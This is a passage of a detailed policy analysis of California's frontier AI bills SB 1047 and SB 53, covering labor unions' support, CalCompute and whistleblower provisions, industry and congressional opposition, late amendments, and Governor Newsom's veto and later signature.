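The unions' reasons for supporting the bills are mostly missing, so the next best guide is what the bills offered them. In June 2024, when SEIU already supported SB 1047, the bill offered labor little power over frontier AI. The version before the committee would have created a five-member Board of Frontier Models to oversee the AI industry, with one seat each for that industry, the open-source community and academia, and two for people chosen by the Legislature's leaders. No seat was reserved for labor, so a place on the regulator does not explain SEIU's early support.

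SB 53 was different, particularly at the start. In April 2025 its only main parts were the plan for CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). These were the two parts with some connection to workers. The rules that made SB 53 a law about catastrophic risk, such as the published safety frameworks, came after the Working Group reported in June. A union that signed up in the spring was endorsing something much closer to ordinary labor business than the bill Newsom signed. The September lists show only that the three unions still supported the bill, or at least had not withdrawn, after it had grown.

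Labor's place in CalCompute also grew. In April 2024, the plan was for the state Department of Technology to hire consultants to design the cluster, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). The final SB 1047 assigned the design to the 14-member consortium instead, and SB 53 later guaranteed labor three seats on it.

The Speaker of the Assembly fills those three seats with representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations." The Senate Rules Committee appoints another three members from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The Secretary of Government Operations, a member of the governor's administration, appoints the remaining eight: four people from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The administration's appointees are therefore a majority, and labor cannot block anything even if it votes with the public-interest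 members. The statute doesn't specify which unions get the seats, though the Federation would be a natural candidate.

The consortium must write a report by 1 January 2027, and the state's cost estimates assume that it stops work then. Members get their expenses but no pay. The report will include advice on giving priority to existing public employees, but the jobs may never exist, so the advice falls well short of a hiring preference. The consortium doesn't run the cluster, and the University of California, where the bill prefers to place it, would not have to follow the advice.

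Still, a union with many members in public services has a real interest in CalCompute. SB 53 calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" with its own staff to maintain it and to support and train its users. The obvious alternative would be for the state to rent capacity from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose employees would then do the work. Unions have often fought over whether public employees or private contractors should provide a public service, and the same question applies to CalCompute even though nothing has been built yet.

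The Government Operations Agency put the cost of the consortium's work at $2.5 million. The agency expected contract workers to do the work because the deadline was so short, even though the project was supposed to recommend ways of favoring public employees.

It seems unlikely that the three seats secured the three endorsements, because the seats are temporary, unpaid and in a minority, and SEIU had supported SB 1047 without any such promise in the June version of the board. The seats are better understood as a courtesy to allies, or as a sign that somebody involved in the drafting thought labor should have a say in public AI infrastructure. Neither the Assembly nor the Senate analysis settles whether a union asked for them.

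### Protection for employees who report a danger

Under California's Labor Code, an employer already cannot forbid an employee to tell a government agency about something she has reasonable cause to think is illegal, or punish her for doing so. This leaves a gap at AI companies, because building or releasing a dangerous model may be legal. The Working Group gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy. That might be reckless without being illegal, so an employee who reported it might not be protected.

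SB 53 narrows the gap by adding new protections to the Labor Code. They apply only to a "covered employee," one who works on the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee has protection if she has reasonable cause to believe that what she reports discloses one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
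- the developer has broken the requirements of SB 53 itself

The second item covers the Working Group's example in many cases. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees managers ignore it can now report a breach of the law. The first item covers dangers even when no one has broken a rule, but only if they are large enough to meet the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. An engineer who thought a model would put thousands of people out of work, or seriously injure ten, could not rely on this item.

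An employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the reports, without names.

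SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or union representatives. The coalition letter that Encode sent to Newsom in support of the bill cited Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, former Meta employees who told the public about the harms of social media "without protections." SB 53 would protect an AI employee who took the same information to a federal agency but would not, on its own terms, protect her for giving it to a newspaper.

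SB 53 also left the Labor Commissioner, an official unions know well, off its list of recipients for employees' reports. The commissioner handles wage claims and retaliation complaints in California, and SB 1047 would have let employees report to her as well as to the Attorney General. The Senate paper still projected costs for her office from enforcing SB 53's protections, but noted that the bill did not clearly assign responsibility for enforcement. This is a practical problem for an employee who has just lost her job and needs to know where to go for help.

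Few members of the three unions can expect to use these rights directly, because the cleaners SEIU represents at AI companies' offices and the ironworkers who build their data centers do not assess the risk of critical safety incidents. The unions' most plausible interest is in the principle that the Labor Code should protect workers who report a serious danger even when their employer has broken no law. A union that represents nurses or home care workers has reason to want that principle established somewhere, and it is easy to start with a small group of AI engineers.

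Employers' groups objected to the same possibility. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Assembly committee that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry" and set a poor precedent. They argued that existing protections were deliberately tied to illegal acts so that everyone knew where the line was. Anthropic, an AI developer subject to the new rules, endorsed them, so the clause was hardly a victory for labor over the whole industry. The committee's paper details the employers' view of the precedent but includes no union's view, so labor's interest in it remains an inference, though a stronger one than any based on the CalCompute seats.

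## The case against the bills from technology companies and investors

Opponents of the two bills wrote at length, mostly about SB 1047, while unions left few written reasons for their support. The opponents included Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, wrote a letter against SB 1047 that more than 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. OpenAI, Meta, Google, the California and U.S. chambers of commerce and several technology trade associations also opposed the bill.

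Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". By then the Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, so opponents had only the Assembly and the governor left to persuade.

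### Liability

Y Combinator's letter made the most alarming claim, that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill then required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what serious harms a model might cause and how far their precautions might fall short. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction would not be perjury. Lovely called the jail claim "flatly untrue" in *Lies and deception*. He was attacking the opponents' campaign, but even Andreessen Horowitz's lawyer partly agreed with him on this point.

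In Andreessen Horowitz's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, the firm's chief legal officer accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct. He argued more narrowly that estimating the risk of a disaster is a matter of judgment, so an officer who left out some remote possibility might later have to defend that choice to a prosecutor. He said lawyers would therefore tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless. This is a much better objection than Y Combinator's, and the Legislature partly addressed it. The California Chamber thought most of the amendments trivial but named the perjury penalty as one of the issues the amendments had touched.

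The dispute over civil liability lasted longer. Wiener said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the developer's size. He said his bill added only a right for the Attorney General to sue if a developer skipped its safety testing or precautions and a catastrophe followed. The final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat. Andreessen Horowitz answered that contracts govern most software use, and that courts often refuse to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses covered by a contract. That reply is weak for the harms in the bill, because people killed by a pathogen or a cyberattack would not have signed a contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely financial.

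The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a veto request on behalf of 14 business groups, compared the developer to an engine designer. The Chamber argued that SB 1047 would require the designer to guarantee that nobody ever built a dangerous car around the engine, and would make the designer automatically liable if somebody did. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, an earlier letter from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, made a similar complaint about a clause in an earlier draft. However, the final bill required reasonable care, and a court would have judged the quality of the developer's precautions, so liability would not have been automatic.

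The Chamber asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out that a stranger would retrain it on weapons data the developer had never used. Someone who retrained a model cheaply would have fallen below the bill's limits for fine-tuners, leaving the original developer as the obvious target for a lawsuit. Courts would have had to settle the question, and until they did, companies planning a release would have had little guidance.

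Wiener told start-ups that they had nothing to fear because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several start-ups in its portfolio had raised well over that amount, and that at least three existing models had passed the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. However, the $100 million limit applied to the computing cost of training one model, not to the money a company had raised. The 3 × 10^25 threshold was for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. The firm's three examples (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4) had used that much computing in their original training, for which the threshold was 10^26 operations.

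The firm was right that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and the final text added one of $10 million. It was also right that the thresholds would cover more models over time. It cited a figure that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer using 3 × 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about ten months. The separate cost test would still have excluded models that were cheap to train.

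### Shutdown and open-source models

Opponents called SB 1047's shutdown requirement a "kill switch". Andreessen Horowitz argued that it applied even to models outside the developer's control, and that hackers could use the switch as easily as regulators could. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system if its developer could turn it off at any time (Lofgren 2024).

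Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. The bill's final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. Lofgren's objection also applies without any bill, because a company that sells access to a model on its own computers can already withdraw that access.

Open-source models were a more serious problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models, and the developers cannot recall them. Lofgren predicted that companies facing liability for misuse would stop publishing, and that small firms would lose models they could never afford to train. She cited a federal review that had advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring them instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S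 Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) raised the same worry about small businesses. In an interview published by a16z, its partner Anjney Midha said the bill would help the largest companies, which could afford lawyers and lobbyists to shape the rules.

Wiener pointed to a new advisory committee on open source and a reserved seat for the open-source community on the regulatory board. Andreessen Horowitz replied that neither was a protection, and that the committee's guidelines could make things worse if courts treated them as evidence of what was reasonable. The firm's argument was stronger on this point, because Wiener answered the complaint about shutdown but did not show that a company could publish a model's weights without worrying about what strangers would do with them.

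How much that matters depends on whether the models are dangerous. If a model could help someone make a weapon, discouraging its release was the purpose of the bill. If it couldn't, the developer could easily show reasonable care. Most opponents thought the danger was speculative. *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, a statement from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that describes itself as center-left, used the phrase "science fiction fantasies."

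The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) noted that nobody had yet used a frontier model to cause mass casualties. It also cited research finding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own, but that finding does not address the risk that a human attacker might get useful help from a model that learns nothing new. Wiener replied by citing recent press reports, including the opinion of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Neither side had decisive evidence about the near future.

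### A job for Washington

OpenAI focused more on who should regulate AI than on the details of the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated 21 August, that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks. He argued that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists and create a patchwork of laws. He thought states could still regulate matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

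OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress, which it described as backing the federal AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing and supporting AI education. It did not describe any of them as requiring developers to test their models. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), published by his office, Wiener said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That was a little unfair, because OpenAI's Jason Kwon did object to giving enforcement to state bodies. But he did not argue that the safety tests themselves were a bad idea.

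Wiener's main answer to Lofgren had been that, apart from the law on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". The California Chamber of Commerce rejected the comparison because federal agencies were already working on AI safety, and said it would support a California bill the following year that built on their standards. A year later, as Wiener had predicted, Congress had still not enacted any national regulation of AI, according to KQED (2025), the San Francisco public broadcaster.

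The federal argument was stronger on the state of the science. Lofgren pointed out that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist. Wiener cited a detailed federal draft and the commitments that large developers had made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that legislators would never legislate if they waited for completely clear standards. Both could be right, as a developer might have had to comply with immature standards until better ones were ready.

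### Whether companies would leave

Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. The firm noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Apple and Meta had recently withheld AI products from the European Union because of EU rules. OpenAI said engineers and entrepreneurs might also leave the state.

Wiener replied that leaving California would not help, because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever their headquarters were. Andreessen Horowitz found no such condition in the text and argued that a developer could escape the bill by moving, because courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. But the firm also claimed that the bill burdened commerce between the states so heavily that it violated the U.S. Constitution. These two arguments are in tension, since a law that developers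 can avoid by leaving the state is less likely to burden the rest of the country.

The European example suggests that companies might withhold a product, which is different from moving their offices. Wiener argued that opponents had made the same prediction about California's data privacy law and been wrong. The Chamber's own figures give him some support, since 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state despite its reputation for regulation. But the precedent is imperfect because SB 1047 would have regulated model development more directly than the privacy law did.

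### The Democrats who joined the opposition

On 15 August 2024 Lofgren and seven other Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him in its existing form. The others were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, J. Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Government Technology called the request an "admittedly unusual move" for members of Congress. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill, with major amendments, the same day.

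Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the amendments were real improvements but not enough. They thought it would be more effective to control the physical materials needed to make a biological weapon. They said they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal interference, but that the national interest was greater in this case.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Lovely noted that she had relied on the eight members and on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom later chose to help lead his Working Group. There was also a rumored personal motive, since Politico had suggested that Pelosi's daughter might one day run against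 Wiener for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections". Her stated objections matched those of her colleagues, so the rumor isn't needed to explain them.

Several of the eight members of Congress represented Silicon Valley, and KQED described the AI industry as having rallied Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to its side. However, a member who thinks a bill will hurt employers in her district needs little persuading to oppose it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, found it surprising that politicians "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" would obstruct a state's attempt to regulate AI.

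OpenAI, the U.S. Chamber, the California Chamber and the R Street coalition all cited at least one of the Democrats who opposed the bill, which made it harder to present the opposition as purely corporate. After Newsom vetoed the bill, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published Lofgren's congratulations to him.

### What opponents said about unions and sponsors

None of these letters from companies, business groups and members of Congress mentions unions. This is partly because the California Chamber sent its veto request four days before SAG-AFTRA announced its support. But SEIU had been listed as a supporter since June, and opponents evidently saw no need to respond to it.

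Lofgren came closest to the unions' concerns. She complained that SB 1047 largely ignored "demonstrable" problems such as workforce displacement and nonconsensual deepfakes, two of the actors' main worries. Wiener replied that California considers one subject per bill, and he listed nine other pending AI bills, including one of SAG-AFTRA's two bills on digital replicas. He added that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed those bills. None of the nine dealt with job losses, so he did not answer that part of her criticism. Lofgren and Eshoo both said they would support the CalCompute and whistleblower provisions, the parts of SB 1047 closest to labor's usual concerns.

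The letter writers attacked the ideas of the bill's sponsors but did not criticize who funded them. Wiener complained that some opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers". The supporters were more willing to talk about money, as when the Hollywood signatories told Newsom about the bill's "billionaire opponents".

### A smaller opposition in 2025

By September 2025 the opposition to SB 53 had softened. The California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto of SB 1047, which they considered unfixable. A year later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed all three as "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, and they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" in a joint letter. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Consumer Technology Association and a few others still opposed the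 bill outright. SIIA and CTA's *SB 1047, Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had requested a veto of the earlier bill.

The three groups' main remaining complaint was that SB 53 concentrated on large developers. They quoted the Working Group's warning that small companies such as China's DeepSeek could also build risky models. In 2024 the Chamber had warned that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups and also miss dangerous models that were cheap to train. A bill that used size as its test could hardly satisfy both complaints. The groups wanted a test based on the risk of each model. They also asked that developers have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty and not be responsible for models that others had substantially modified.

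Anthropic changed its position more clearly. Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024 partly to meet the company's concerns, according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had called the bill "a promising first step", but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about it because detailed testing requirements might quickly go out of date. On 8 September 2025 Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

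In its letter to legislators, Anthropic said the bill would make practices that it and its main rivals already followed legally binding, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Anthropic had an interest in such a law, which would cost it little and bind its competitors. Its argument may still be right, but the endorsement is better evidence that the bill was affordable than that it was strong.

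OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz appear on neither side of the Assembly's September list. Their trade associations' positions are weak evidence of their own, as the Chamber of Progress, for one, says it does not speak for individual companies. The web address of a Politico report that KQED linked to refers to OpenAI's "apparent input" into the latest amendments. If that is right, OpenAI helped shape the bill without publicly backing it. The other three may have been working through associations or decided that the narrower bill was not worth a public fight.

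### The amendments of 5 September

The text that Wiener published on 5 September contained the last in a series of concessions. The Assembly committee had approved a stronger version 10 to 0 in July, and its staff wrote that the later changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Wiener also had to consider Newsom's office, which could block the bill again.

| Provision | Version the committee approved in July | Text after the September amendments |
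|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Over $100 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Power to change which developers the bill covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
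| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |

Several changes to SB 53 answered complaints about both bills. Andreessen Horowitz had said that auditors lacked agreed standards to apply, and that regulators would have unchecked power to widen the law. The amended SB 53 required no audits and left its scope to the Legislature. It also allowed the state to accept compliance with federal rules that were at least as strict, which reduced the risk of duplication. Cities and counties were barred from passing their own laws on frontier models.

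The reduced penalties were much lower than those in a similar bill that New York's legislature had recently passed, which set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even so, the three business groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive. Wiener had also taken internal risk assessments out of public view, but the groups objected that quarterly summaries of them were unnecessary and that hackers or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state.

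Developers often hire outside workers to audit a model or to attack it in search of weaknesses, which is known as red-teaming. The committee's staff noted that, after the change to its whistleblower provisions, SB 53 would no longer protect these workers. They might be the first to notice a serious danger, and a developer could retaliate by not hiring them again.

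## Why Governor Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

By the time SB 53 reached Newsom in September 2025, Wiener had weakened it in several places to answer its opponents, and Newsom signed it within a week. However, when Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047 a year earlier, he had called for rather different changes, and in some respects for a broader law.

### Dreamforce, September 2024

Newsom first discussed SB 1047 at length in public on 17 September 2024, the day he also signed the actors' two replica bills in Los Angeles. He was speaking with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, at Dreamforce, the software company's annual conference in San Francisco. *Governor Newsom Fireside Chat with Salesforce Chair & CEO Marc Benioff* (2024), a press notice from the Office of the Governor of California, lists AI, climate change and the state's business climate as the topics. Benioff is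 godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Backstage, Newsom had watched two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign the bill.

*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes Newsom telling Benioff on stage, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness." He then spoke of the impact of signing the wrong bills over several years. This is a worry about the state's reputation, and someone who holds it could oppose a bill that would do little damage by itself.

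Newsom was more specific about open-source models. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he said the bill could have an "outsized impact" and a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz had made the same objection that summer, and Wiener had never fully answered it.

Newsom also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and added that he could not "solve for everything". Roll Call reported that the eight House Democrats had drawn the same distinction in their letter of 15 August. It is a reasonable way to choose among bills when time is short, but it works badly for disasters, because the risk would be demonstrated only when the disaster happened. Newsom seems to have partly recognized this, since he told the same audience that he had a deep sense of responsibility to address some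 of the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he thought even its biggest promoters shared.

### The veto message, argument by argument

Newsom (2024) gave his official explanation twelve days later, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then criticised the bill's scope. SB 1047 covered only the largest, most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. The small drug-design system that proposed chemical warfare agents gives this argument some support. But fixing that gap would mean covering more models, and most of the bill's opponents wanted the law to cover fewer.

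He next objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether a system ran in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The setting is what matters for a problem like bias in hiring, so a law that ignored it would be badly designed. The argument fits misuse less well, because a developer who releases a general chatbot doesn't choose the setting. One person might use the model to draft emails while another asks it about pathogens.

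Newsom also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what the systems can do and how quickly that is changing. He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was more adaptable than he acknowledged, because regulators could have changed which models it covered.

Newsom agreed with much of Wiener's case. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that the federal government should handle these risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided it was based on science.

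Newsom did not mention open-source developers, civil liability or the duty to be able to shut a model down in his veto message. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* lists all three among the complaints that were never addressed in SB 1047, and Newsom himself had raised one of them at Dreamforce twelve days earlier. He may have changed his mind in that time about which reasons mattered, but it seems much more likely that he left some of his reasons out of the message.

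### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener responded the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He described the criticisms as contradictory because they held that the bill went too far and not far enough, and that the risks were urgent but called for caution. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That answers only part of the objection, because experts can draft a bill without anyone having done the kind of study Newsom described.

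His complaint about timing was stronger. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes to the bill". This is one side's account, but Newsom's handling of another bill lends it some support. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks the day before, Newsom said he had offered several amendments that its backers did not accept, the Los Angeles Times reported. He made no such claim about SB 1047. At any time between February and August, he could have asked for a bill that covered small models or took account of how models are used, if he wanted one.

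### The Working Group and its report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he would work with Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on guardrails for AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li led the resulting Working Group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former California Supreme Court justice, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, head of UC Berkeley's computing college. All three leaders came from universities or research institutions, not from technology companies or unions.

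The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, without endorsing any bill. Under the slogan "trust but verify", it argued that developers should disclose what they know about their models' risks and that others should be able to check those disclosures. It compared AI developers with the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer.

Newsom had also asked for an empirical study, and the experts he chose found that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft, making those risks less hypothetical. Wiener quoted this finding in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a release his office issued before Newsom decided on SB 53.

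The table sets the group's advice, as quoted or described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, against the enacted bill.

| Working Group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Look at marginal risk: what a model adds to the dangers of existing technology, such as search engines | Largely followed; excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form |
| Require openness about risks and the steps taken against them | Followed, but with no standards for what companies disclose |
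| Oversee models used inside the company as well as released ones | Partly followed, through confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Followed, though the state need not review reports from the public |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Followed for some employees; contractors left out |
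| Have outsiders evaluate developers' safety practices | Audits left out; developers need only describe their use of outside assessors |
| Avoid thresholds based on the size of the developer | Not followed; the main duties depend on revenue |
| Make it possible to update the thresholds and change what they measure | Partly followed; the Department of Technology advises, and the Legislature must act |

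SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It dropped the audits, and it lets companies redact trade secrets and other sensitive details from what they publish. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, pointed out that the bill gives the state no authority to review the redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted safety plans. Companies must keep the full versions for five years, which would help in a lawsuit but doesn't let officials check them in the meantime.

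The group's three leaders were careful in their public praise, saying in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

### The governor's office and the final amendments

In 2025 the governor's office did work on the bill before it passed. While the outcome was still uncertain, Johnson reported in CalMatters that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the office had helped shape the final amendments. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", and the governor's office printed the remark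 in its press release, so it evidently did not dispute the account.

Nobody has said which changes the governor's office asked for. A spokesperson for Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that they were unable to say who was behind particular edits, and Wiener said in an interview on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details. Mebust said that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, which still opposed the bill. Newsom's office may have pressed for the removal of audits, accepted the removal as a change that TechNet's members wanted, or had no view on it.

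Newsom strongly hinted at his decision on 24 September 2025, the day after SB 53 reached him. At an event in New York with former president Bill Clinton, he said he had a bill on his desk that struck the right balance, and that "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," according to Bloomberg Law's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025). He didn't name the bill, and his office declined to clarify. After he signed SB 53, Gutierrez treated the remark as a description of that bill in the Los Angeles Times report *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, which is very probably right.

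### The signing message

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) presented the law as the product of his own initiative. He had called on experts to study frontier models, and SB 53 built on the "roadmap" their report had given the state. He said the law would help California monitor and respond to safety incidents, and offered it as a blueprint for other places while the country had no national standards.

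About a third of the letter concerns the federal government. Newsom wrote that if Congress or a federal agency adopted standards at least as protective as SB 53, California should align with them so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting rules. SB 53 already allowed for this in incident reporting, and he encouraged the Legislature to do more if necessary, while keeping the "high bar" that the law had set. OpenAI had asked for more, wanting the state to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with California's law.

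In his letter on SB 53, Newsom did not return to his 2024 objections about small specialised models and the settings in which people use AI. He also did not explain why he accepted a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 after criticising it in SB 1047.

### Unions and workers in the official documents

Neither message contains the words "union" or "labor", or any reference to SAG-AFTRA or actors. The word "workforce" appears twice in the veto message, first where Newsom praised California's "diverse and motivated workforce" as a reason for its lead in AI, and then where he listed "disruptions in the workforce" among the current risks that other bills addressed. He said he would look for a better approach with the Legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics.

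In his signing message, the governor mentioned no workers except researchers and developers, whom he listed among the state's strengths. In the accompanying press release, his office counted AI job postings and credited Google, Apple and Nvidia with creating hundreds of thousands of jobs. It also listed whistleblower protection and the CalCompute consortium among the law's achievements, but left out the consortium's three seats reserved for labor. He did not mention unions in the Dreamforce remarks that reporters quoted either, though these are fragments of a long conversation.

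Labor was also missing from some of the publicity aimed at the governor. While SB 53 was on Newsom's desk, Wiener's office issued a release quoting eight supporters, who were company founders, academics and nonprofit leaders. None spoke for a union, although three labor organizations had registered support for the bill.

The absence of unions from the two messages is weak evidence that they had no influence. A governor writes such a message to give public reasons for a decision, and he would not want to cite a union's request as one of them, whichever way he decided. No technology company or trade association is named in either message, though the companies clearly had influence. Newsom said that his administration had worked with industry, and Wiener's office confirmed that companies took part in the talks on SB 53. A union leader's phone call to the governor would likewise go unmentioned.

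Newsom did not publicly credit unions with any part of his decision to sign SB 53. He used the Working Group's report to defend the decision, but he did not use the unions' endorsement.

### Did SB 53 meet his objections, or the industry's?

One interpretation is that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it was flawed, commissioned the study it lacked, and signed SB 53 because it was based on the results. A more political interpretation is that he vetoed a bill that powerful companies hated and signed one they could accept. The headline of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reflects the political interpretation. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, had blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry.

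Either reading would lead us to expect Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024 and, in 2025, to sign SB 53, a narrower bill that had an expert report behind it and created no new liability for harm. The experts' preference for transparency also suited companies that already published much of the required information. The signature and the praise that followed it therefore do little to show which reading is right.

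They come apart where Newsom's stated objections differed from the industry's. The objections in his veto message fared poorly:

- **Small models.** SB 53 kept the computing threshold and added a revenue test for its main duties, and the late amendments removed smaller models that an earlier version had covered.
- **Setting and use.** Developers must state a model's intended uses, but their duties do not depend on them.
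- **Evidence.** The Working Group supplied the study he had asked for, and the new reports should produce more evidence about what frontier models can do.
- **Severe consequences.** The maximum penalty fell to $1 million, and it punishes failures to publish, report or follow a framework, not the harm itself.

The California Chamber's objections to SB 1047 are a good guide to the bill Newsom signed, unlike the ones in his veto message. The Chamber had objected to liability, the effect on open source, the shutdown requirement and the rules for cloud providers. SB 53 imposes no new liability for harm, which had also been the main threat to open-source developers, and it has no shutdown requirement or rules for cloud providers.

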